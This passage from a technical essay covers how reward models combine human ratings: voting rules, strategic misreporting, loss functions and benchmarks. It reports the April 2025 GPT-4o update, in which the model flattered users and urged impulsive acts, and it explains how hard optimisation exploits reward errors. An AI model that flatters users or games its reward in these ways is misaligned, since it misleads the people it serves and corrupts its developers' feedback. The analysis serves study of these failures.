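1. Estimate each rater's feature weights from that rater's own comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Put a margin of error around each rater's estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. Repeat this for every set of weights within the margins, which gives a range of possible medians.
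4. Judge each candidate model by the lowest reward it could have within that range.
5. Choose the model for which this lowest reward is highest.

The restriction is that models must be able to raise or lower each feature, on average, without affecting the others. The best model then has each feature at its maximum if the median weight on it is positive and at its minimum if the median is negative. In effect, raters hold a separate majority vote on each feature. If a rater likes humour and the median weight on humour is negative, claiming to love humour leaves the median where it is, and claiming to dislike it can only lower the median. If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, every rater would do best by reporting honestly.

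Real features are rarely independent. An answer can't become much more detailed without becoming longer, so a rater who likes detail but hates length may have a reason to misreport one of those preferences.

Since the developer has to estimate the weights, some incentive to lie remains. With d features and n comparisons per rater, it is at most of the order of κ√(d/n), where κ is smaller the better the rater's comparisons cover everything a model might do. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The welfare lost when everyone is honest is at most of the order of

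√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and another coverage factor. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of a mean, and the second comes from estimation. The second term falls to the size of the first only when n reaches k³, or a million comparisons from each of 100 raters. The method may do better in practice than this bound suggests, but the bound offers little comfort to a developer with a normal budget.

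The first term also depends on a questionable lemma, that the median weight approaches the mean as raters are added if the weights are drawn independently from a distribution without heavy tails. This is true if the distribution is symmetric, but not in general. For instance, if one feature distinguishes C from A, the weights on it have a mean of 2.2 and a median of −3, as found earlier for that pair. The method then chooses A and loses more than half of the total utility, however many raters take part. So the method protects the total only when minorities with intense preferences are absent or balance each other out.

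Kleine Buening and colleagues study comparisons, but much of their analysis carries over to ratings. Gibbard's theorem covers scores, so the impossibility result also applies to them. The argument for honesty starts from reported weights, which a developer could estimate by regressing each rater's scores on the features. Exaggerating scores would inflate some of these weights without changing their signs, so the rater would gain nothing. The exact error bounds come from the Bradley–Terry model and would need a new proof for scores.

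### Medians of scores

A simpler idea is to pick the answer with the highest median score. In the example, the medians of the rescaled scores are 1 for A, 0.67 for B and 0 for C, so A wins. Exaggeration has little effect. If one type X rater lowers B to 0, B's median falls only to 0.6, and if both type Y raters raise B to 1, it stays at 0.67.

The method isn't completely strategyproof. If A's median had been 0.63, the same type X rater could have made A overtake B. But a single rater can move a median only as far as the next score, while they can move a sum by the full length of the scale.

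This protection doesn't help in the example, because the median gives the type X raters the result they would otherwise have to exaggerate to get. A median ignores how far the other scores are from the middle one, so the type Y raters' strong dislike of A counts no more than mild dislike would. Medians make more sense when raters are all estimating the same thing, such as the number of factual errors in an answer, because extreme scores are then probably mistakes.

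### Random dictatorship in a single model

A developer could build a random dictatorship by training one model per rater and picking among them at random. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that one model is usually enough. They too treat utilities as weighted sums of features, and they summarise a model by its average effect on those features, which they call its impact. A person's welfare depends only on this average. A single model that sometimes answers one way and sometimes another can therefore give everyone the same expected welfare as a lottery over many models. (In borderline cases, one model can only come arbitrarily close.)

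The analysis treats each use of the model as a choice between two responses. This avoids the main problem raised by Gibbard's theorem, because raters have no reason to lie in a vote between two options. Two kinds of rule are strategyproof in this setting. One decides each choice by majority vote, and the other follows a rater chosen at random, using probabilities that the developer must fix before seeing any reports.

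Suppose the pairs A and B, A and C, and B and C come up equally often in the example. Always picking the better answer would give an average total utility of 19.3, and tossing a coin would give 15.7. Following a random rater, known as a random dictatorship, gives 14.9, which is worse than the coin, and majority voting gives 12. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure achievable welfare as the improvement over a coin toss, and they prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all of it in the worst case. The worst case arises when a small group has a strong preference and a large majority has a weak one in the opposite direction, as in the example.

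They also find that ordinary training on pooled comparisons is close to a random dictatorship, which draws a rater for each choice and copies what that rater would say. If the pairs in the training data match those in use, the two methods give people the same expected welfare. This holds in the example, where the Bradley–Terry rewards calculated earlier give an average total of 14.9, the same as random dictatorship.

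Pooled training is strategyproof only in the limit where raters never make mistakes. The equivalence also assumes that the model picks each response with exactly the probability the fitted formula gives it. If further training pushes the model towards the response with the highest reward, the result is a Borda count, and the type Y raters can again gain by lying about B and C.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their methods to people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. In all four datasets, the strategyproof method lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare, and it lost less when majorities were larger. This suggests that the worst case is rare. However, Wojtowicz and colleagues inferred utilities from choices using the Bradley–Terry model, so strong preferences that don't show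 up as more consistent choices would be missing from the figures. On the chatbot data, maximising total welfare, ordinary pooled training and the strategyproof rule each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have.

### Random checks

In *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, Núñez and Pivato use the ordinary voting rule nearly all the time but occasionally replace it with a random check, much as tax authorities use random audits to deter evasion. For rankings, the check picks one voter and two alternatives at random, and the alternative that voter ranked higher wins. A voter who lied about which of the two they prefer therefore gets the one they like less.

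This check wouldn't deter exaggerated scores, because a type X rater can lower B almost to 0 and still rank it above C. For scores, Núñez and Pivato instead use lotteries, which work in the same way as the random threshold. A type X rater who scores B at 0 instead of 2/3 then loses an average of 2/9 of a unit of rescaled utility if they are checked. For approvals, they count a ballot as honest if it approves every option the voter values above their own average, and prove that a suitable random rule can reward honest ballots too.

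Rare checks barely reduce the expected total utility. In the example, a 1% chance of a check lowers it from 18 to about 17.99. But checks must be frequent enough to outweigh the gain from lying. Let q be the chance of a check and N the number of raters, so that each rater faces a check with probability q/N. Núñez and Pivato prove that q can shrink towards zero as N grows if every rater thinks the chance of a near-tie falls faster than 1/N. This assumption is reasonable if one answer has a clear lead, but it is false if raters see the race as even and each other's votes as independent, because the chance of a near-tie then falls no faster than 1/√N.

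How often the check must decide the result depends heavily on the number of raters. Suppose a type X rater knows that the population has the three-to-two mix and that the other raters are random draws from it. In a panel of about 1,000, lowering their score for B to 0 switches the winner to A roughly once in 2,500 cases, for a gain of 1/3. For this to leave the rater worse off on average, the check would have to decide the result more than a third of the time, and smaller exaggerations would still benefit the rater. With 10,000 raters, B's expected lead is almost nine standard deviations, so very rare checks would be enough.

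Random checks are a good idea for large elections with a clear leader, but they don't transfer well to reward models, where a rater can gain from misreporting even without a near-tie. Each score shifts the reward by an amount proportional to 1/N, and so is the rater's chance of facing a check, so adding raters doesn't help. In the idealised case with β = 10, a type X rater who lowers B to 0 gains about 0.35/N in rescaled utility. To deter this, the check would have to replace the trained model's answer with one rater's choice about 61% of the time.

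### Payments and accuracy weights

Payments can give raters a reason to report honestly without any loss of total utility, at least in theory. Several proposals for RLHF extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which people report what each result is worth to them and pay for the loss they cause to others. If a dollar is worth one unit of utility to everyone in the example, C wins with a total of $20. Without one of the type Y raters, B would win, and the other four raters would get $12 of value instead of $10. Each type Y rater therefore pays $2. The type X raters pay nothing, because C would still win if any one of them were absent. A single type X rater could make B win by exaggerating, but would have to pay $4 for a result worth only $2 more to them than C.

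The mechanism maximises willingness to pay, so it favours wealthier raters, as the prices discussed earlier did. Groups of raters can also cheat it. If two type X raters each claim that A is worth $100, A wins, and neither pays anything because A would have won on the other's claim alone. Developers would also have to charge some raters, whom they normally pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues think financial incentives are often impractical for this kind of work.

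Kleine Buening and colleagues summarise a method by Hao and Duan that uses reputation to discourage misreporting. Raters give feedback in sequence, and the system combines it as a weighted average. Over time, it learns who is most accurate and adjusts the weights so that raters who misreport lose influence later. Hao and Duan assume that raters want to influence the estimated reward, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters care about what the final model does.

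Accuracy weights suit questions with checkable answers, such as whether a program runs. On questions of taste, the system can measure accuracy only against other people's ratings, so it would mark the type Y raters as inaccurate for disagreeing with the majority. Reducing their weight by just over a sixth is enough to make A beat B. Raters who expect this may copy the majority, as they might to earn a bonus. A patient manipulator could also rate honestly for months to build up weight, then use it on the one question they care about.

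### Groups that misreport together

Most of these methods assume that raters act alone, so an organised campaign is a different kind of threat. Some RLHF researchers assume that an adversary has corrupted a fraction of the data and try to limit the damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite Mandal and colleagues, who let the adversary change both the answers and the feedback, and two papers in which the adversary can only flip preferences.

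Methods differ widely in how much influence they give to a small group. The 41 outsiders could change the winner when their scores are added to those of 1,000 honest raters. Under a random dictatorship, which follows the preference of one rater chosen at random, they would raise A's chance of winning only from 60% to 61.6%. The median score for each answer barely moves unless there are many outsiders.

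Identifying the corrupted ratings is harder, because an honest minority can also give unusual ratings. A developer who discards ratings that differ from the majority's may remove a campaign's ratings, but in the example this would first discard the ratings of the two people who value C at 10.

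## Training a reward model on the scores

After collecting ratings and deciding whether to rescale them, a developer trains the reward model by adjusting its neural network to minimize the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's rewards fit the data. Different losses can produce different rewards from the same ratings and can change which answer gets the highest reward.

### What each loss learns

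The simplest loss for scores is squared error. If the network gives an answer the reward r and a rater scored it s, the loss is (r − s)². Averaged over everyone who scored the answer, this equals

(r − mean score)² + (variance of the scores).

The network cannot change the variance, so the loss is lowest when r is the mean score for that prompt and answer.

When raters give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the network predicts the probability p that a rater will approve. The loss is −log p after a thumbs-up and −log(1 − p) after a thumbs-down. The average loss is lowest when p equals the approval rate. Networks usually compute p from its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Using the log-odds as the reward stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise in approval from 98% to 99% adds about as much reward as a rise from 50% to 67%.

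A developer can also turn scores into comparisons by recording which of two answers each rater scored higher, then fit the Bradley–Terry model. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

This discards m, the gap between the two scores. There are two common ways to put it back:

- as a weight: −m × log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))
- as a margin: −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m)

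Suppose the five raters write down their utilities as scores (3, 2 and 0 for type X, 0, 6 and 10 for type Y) and, for the yes/no loss, approve whatever they score above their own average. The best-fitting rewards are:

| Loss | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on scores | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 | C |
| Yes/no loss on approvals | 60% | 100% | 40% | B |
| Bradley–Terry, gap discarded | 0.27 | 0 | −0.27 | A |
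| Bradley–Terry, gap as a margin | 0.87 | 0.34 | −1.20 | A |
| Bradley–Terry, gap as a weight | −0.66 | 0.34 | 0.32 | B |

The margin fails to help the type Y raters because the slope of the margin loss is never steeper than 1, however large m is. This limits each comparison's influence on the rewards, so three mild preferences outweigh two strong ones. If the loss is weighted by m instead, that influence grows in proportion to m.

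If there were only two answers, the weighted loss would always give the higher reward to the one with the higher total score. Type Y raters prefer C to B by 8 points in total and type X raters prefer B to C by 6, so C would get the higher reward. With three answers, one set of rewards has to fit every pair. Of the 15 points of difference between A and B, 12 are in B's favour, and this lifts B's reward just above C's. A developer can recover the mean scores from pairs by using squared error on the gap, (r(winner) − r(loser) − m)², as Whitfill and Slocum did with prices. In the example this selects C.

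### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

For years it was unclear whether regression on ratings or Bradley–Terry training worked better, because no public dataset had both ratings and preferences for the same answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) supplied one. Three to five annotators rated each of two answers to a prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. They then said which answer was better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better). The final dataset had 7,118 pairs.

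Ratings and direct comparisons mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the stated preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons derived from ratings also gave weak results in the researchers' early experiments, so they trained the Bradley–Terry models on the direct comparisons.

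They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must give the better of two answers the higher reward. These are the scores out of 100:

| Loss | Trained from the base model | Trained further from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Bradley–Terry, gap discarded | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley–Terry, gap as a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
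| Bradley–Terry, gap as a weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Weighting each preference by its size made Bradley–Terry training perform as well as regression, and combining the two worked best. A final step moved the network's parameters further in the direction that the second round of training had moved them. This raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on 1 October 2024. The differences are small, given that a score near 93 has a standard error of about half a point from chance alone.

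Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data doesn't matter much if the loss uses all the information in it. This is reasonable for their dataset, but they had removed most of the disagreement beforehand. For each pair they kept only the three most similar annotations, then dropped pairs where those three differed widely or averaged out to no preference. This raised agreement between annotators (weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) from 0.49 to 0.88. If the five raters in the example had annotated A and C, the three most similar annotations would have been those of the type X raters, so the filtering would have removed the type Y raters' views before training.

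The comparison is also little evidence of whether the sizes of the rewards are meaningful, because RewardBench checks only their order. The regression model's predictions stay roughly between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, while the best Bradley–Terry model's rewards range from −33.5 to 2.7. Bradley–Terry rewards can't be compared across prompts, because adding a constant to every reward for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

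### Newer models and benchmarks

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, kept the weighted loss and collected over 40,000 pairs, including programming tasks and 13 languages besides English. They dropped RewardBench because the top models already scored above 95% on it, and because some of its tasks had formatting that revealed the answer or relied on GPT-4's judgment of which answer was better.

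On RM-Bench, a harder test, their best model scored 82.4%, against 70.1% for the previous best published result. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, another of their models scored 73.7%, against 64.3%. On RM-Bench's hardest problems, where the worse answer is longer or has more elaborate formatting, the 2024 model that had led RewardBench scored only 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

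The new models were also less accurate when the incorrect answer was long. The model trained on English data scored a short correct answer above a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but above a long incorrect one only 59.8% of the time. The multilingual model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

A weighted loss also depends on how annotators use words like "much better". Two companies supplied the annotators, and those from one company gave noticeably stronger judgements. Wang and colleagues suggest that this company may have trained its annotators to do so, or that the other company's annotators had easier prompts. If training is the reason, the weighted loss gives some pairs more influence because of who annotated them.

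Reward models that write a critique before giving a score did better still, at 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench. Averaging 32 critiques raised these figures to 85.5% and 78.6%. But a single critique takes over a hundred times as much computation as an ordinary reward, which makes the method less practical for training.

Another approach is to predict a probability for each grade on a scale, as the model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does. It can therefore represent an answer that some people love and others hate. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. However, the model treats two answers' grades as independent when it predicts a comparison between them. In the example, C gets a 0 from 60% of raters and a 10 from 40%, while A gets a 3 from 60% and a 0 from 40%. If the grades are drawn independently, A beats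 C 36% of the time, C beats A 40% of the time and the rest are ties. But A actually beats C 60% of the time, because the raters who give A a 3 are the same ones who give C a 0. Separate distributions capture disagreement about each answer but leave out how the same raters graded the other answers.

### Choosing a loss as choosing a voting rule

Since ordinary Bradley–Terry training amounts to a Borda count, a developer might ask which losses correspond to other voting rules. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose losses for two of them. The Copeland rule ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. Their Kemeny loss for one comparison is

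σ(−(r(winner) − r(loser)) / τ).

When τ is small, this is close to 0 if the rewards agree with the rater and close to 1 if they don't, so the total counts disagreements.

The Copeland loss is less convincing. It levels off for large reward gaps, with a small penalty to keep the gaps finite:

−tanh(β × (σ(gap / τ) − ½)) + (λ / 2) × gap².

The theorem that links this loss to Copeland's rule uses a count of the answers that the trained rewards place below a given answer, but it doesn't show that those rewards match the majority votes among raters. When the first term has levelled off and the penalty is negligible, each comparison adds −1 to the total loss if the rewards rank the two answers as the rater did, and +1 if they don't. Minimising the total then gives the Kemeny ranking again. The two rules differ only when majority votes form a cycle, but the difference matters if a developer is supposed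 to choose between them.

An and colleagues are right that developers should choose the rule deliberately, but none of these losses recovers total utility from comparisons. In the example, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all rank A first and C last.

A more powerful network would not remove the disagreement between people. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from treating different answers as the same. The other comes from pooled preferences that no single set of rewards can fit, such as when two thirds of comparisons favour answer A over B, B over C and C over A. A more detailed representation of the answers reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it separates answers that people disagree about. In tests on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers,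 the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

### How training can override a unanimous preference

If every rater prefers one answer to another, a reward model should rank them the same way, as an unrestricted Borda count does. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that Bradley–Terry training can fail to do this if rewards are linear, meaning that each reward is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Rewards are linear in this sense when only the model's final layer is trained and the rest of the network stays fixed. The theorem covers every convex loss of the usual kind, even if each rater ranks all the answers without error. Training with such a loss can also produce a ranking that differs from the majority's when a linear reward could have matched it.

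Their construction works with the five raters. Suppose A has the features (2, 1), B has (1, 1) and C has (0, 0). A type X rater's utility is the sum of the two features, which gives the usual 3, 2 and 0. A type Y rater's utility is 10, minus 6 times the first feature, plus 2 times the second, which gives 0, 6 and 10. Each answer also has a near-copy. The copies of A and B are 0.01 lower on the first feature, and the copy of C, C′, has the features (−0.01, 0.02). Every rater prefers C′ to C, by 0.01 units for type X and 0.1 for type Y.

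Bradley–Terry training on all pairs gives the first feature a weight of about 0.26 and the second about 0.02. The reward for C′ is −0.01 × 0.26 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about −0.002, while the reward for C is 0. The model therefore gives C the higher reward, although all five raters prefer C′. The fit depends almost entirely on the raters' disagreements over A, B, C and their near-copies. Because C and C′ are so similar, ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss.

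Training the reward model with squared error on the raters' scores would avoid the mistake. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so is the average, and a linear model can learn it exactly. In the example, the average is 4 for C and 4.046 for C′. This advantage comes from having honest scores on a shared scale, and it disappears if the scores are neither honest nor on a shared scale.

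Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Developers usually train the whole network, which can then learn new features, and the reversal in the example leaves each rater only slightly worse off. Later work shows that a more flexible reward model does not fully solve the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the failure to rewards that are polynomials of limited degree. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy also show that training respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, though it can still go against majorities.

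Ge and colleagues propose a replacement rule that follows unanimous preferences and, where possible, the majority's ranking. It builds the ranking from the top down, following Copeland's order as far as a linear reward allows. Nasipuri and colleagues instead let each answer's reward depart slightly from the linear formula, and look for the smallest total departure that satisfies both requirements. These corrections can't be applied to unseen answers, so they also developed a version whose linear part can be used alone. On data with labels from individual annotators, this version broke the two requirements 16% less often than Bradley–Terry training did. Both approaches reduce a real fault, but they follow majorities, so they would still rank A above C.

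### Thumbs-up data in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

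The thumbs data was one of several possible causes of the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that this probably amplified the problem, but it has not published a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs data.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which generally looked good, and gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. The user trials relied on measures such as thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. They shared a bias with the new reward signal, because a model that wins approval by agreeing with people will do well on both.

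OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This distinction matters for whether approvals measure utility. Suppose someone asks whether to leave their job to start a business. They give a thumbs-up to an enthusiastic answer and a thumbs-down to one that points out they have two months' savings. Six months later, they wish they had read the second answer more carefully. They understood the question and rated both answers honestly, but they hadn't yet seen the consequences of the advice.

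A click can be thought of as

value on reflection + pleasure of the moment + random error.

Ratings partly reflect how pleasant an answer is to read, which systematically favours answers that agree with the user. This error runs in the same direction for most users, so collecting more ratings or rescaling each person's ratings will not remove it.

Later judgements aren't always better, because people forget details and may blame good advice for a bad result that was due to luck. Most of a joke's value is the pleasure of the moment. A developer could ask a random sample of users about the same answer immediately and again a few weeks later, then see which kinds of answer lose approval. For personal advice, the later judgement seems much closer to what the person values, and a correction based on it would be worth the delay.

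### Why hard optimisation magnifies errors

Any reward can be written as true value plus error. In the idealised case used earlier, training with strength β multiplies the odds of one answer against another by

exp(β × difference in true value) × exp(β × difference in error).

Suppose a long answer is worth 0.5 less than a short one, but the reward model overrates it by 1 because of its length. The reward then favours the long answer by 0.5. Light optimisation (β = 1) multiplies the odds of the long answer by 1.6, which makes the model slightly wordy, but hard optimisation (β = 10) multiplies them by 148, so the model almost always gives the worse answer.

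Training also favours answers whose errors are in their favour. If true values and errors are independent and follow bell curves, the share of a high-scoring answer's apparent lead that is real is, on average,

variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

When the two variances are equal, half the lead is error. As training continues, the model produces answers less like those the raters saw, so the errors tend to grow and the real share of the lead shrinks. Dong and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and others, who found that the gap between a learned model's rewards and the true rewards widens along smooth curves as optimisation becomes stronger.

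Errors in the spacing of the scale matter even when the answers are ranked correctly. Because of the penalty for moving away from the original model, training makes the largest changes where the reward gaps are largest. If the reward is the log-odds of approval, training gives the same weight to raising approval from 98% to 99% on one prompt as to raising it from 50% to 67% on another. If raters reserve five stars for exceptional answers but the developer treats every step as equal, training gives too little weight to producing exceptional answers.

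### Testing the finished model

Most benchmarks measure how often a reward model agrees with a recorded preference. In the example, this test picks the wrong model. The Bradley–Terry rewards rank the answers A, B, C and agree with 60% of the raters' comparisons. The mean scores rank them C, B, A and agree with only 40%, although they match total utility exactly. If each comparison is weighted by the gap between the rater's scores, agreement falls to 31% for the Bradley–Terry rewards and rises to 69% for the mean scores. A developer should therefore hold out some scores or prices as well as comparisons, and check whether the model predicts the size of a preference. This check still relies on the raters' scales being comparable.

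Researchers should report errors for each rater as well as overall. In the example, a model that predicts the mean scores perfectly has a typical error of 3.2 points, which combines 2.6 for type X raters with 3.9 for type Y. Raj's per-rater corrections for PRISM reduced the average error but made predictions worse for more than a quarter of raters.

The developer needs to test enough people from each minority group to get a clear result. If a group makes up 5% of a test panel of 1,000 and each person judges one pair, an accuracy of 70% for that group has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Recruiting 500 people from the group would reduce the error to about 2 points. The developer should also look for groups defined by their answers, such as people who consistently prefer bluntness, because age or education may not identify them.

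None of these tests can detect errors on answers that only the trained system produces. To find those errors, the developer needs a panel of people who supplied none of the training ratings and who resemble the system's users. Results from Wang and colleagues show why automated judges are not enough. They trained a chatbot with their reward models and tested it on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers. Training with the English reward model, whose scores were much more affected by length, raised the chatbot's score from 62.4 to 87.0, while training with the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. Human judges who read the answers closely might agree with this ranking, but the judging model may also favour long answers, as the reward model does.

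Panel members should compare the new system with the old one on their own questions, without knowing which is which. They should also say how much the difference matters to them, because in the example a majority vote would choose a system that always gives A. Some of them should judge the same answers again after a few weeks. Experts should separately look for specific faults such as flattery. The developer should decide before the test which findings would stop the release.
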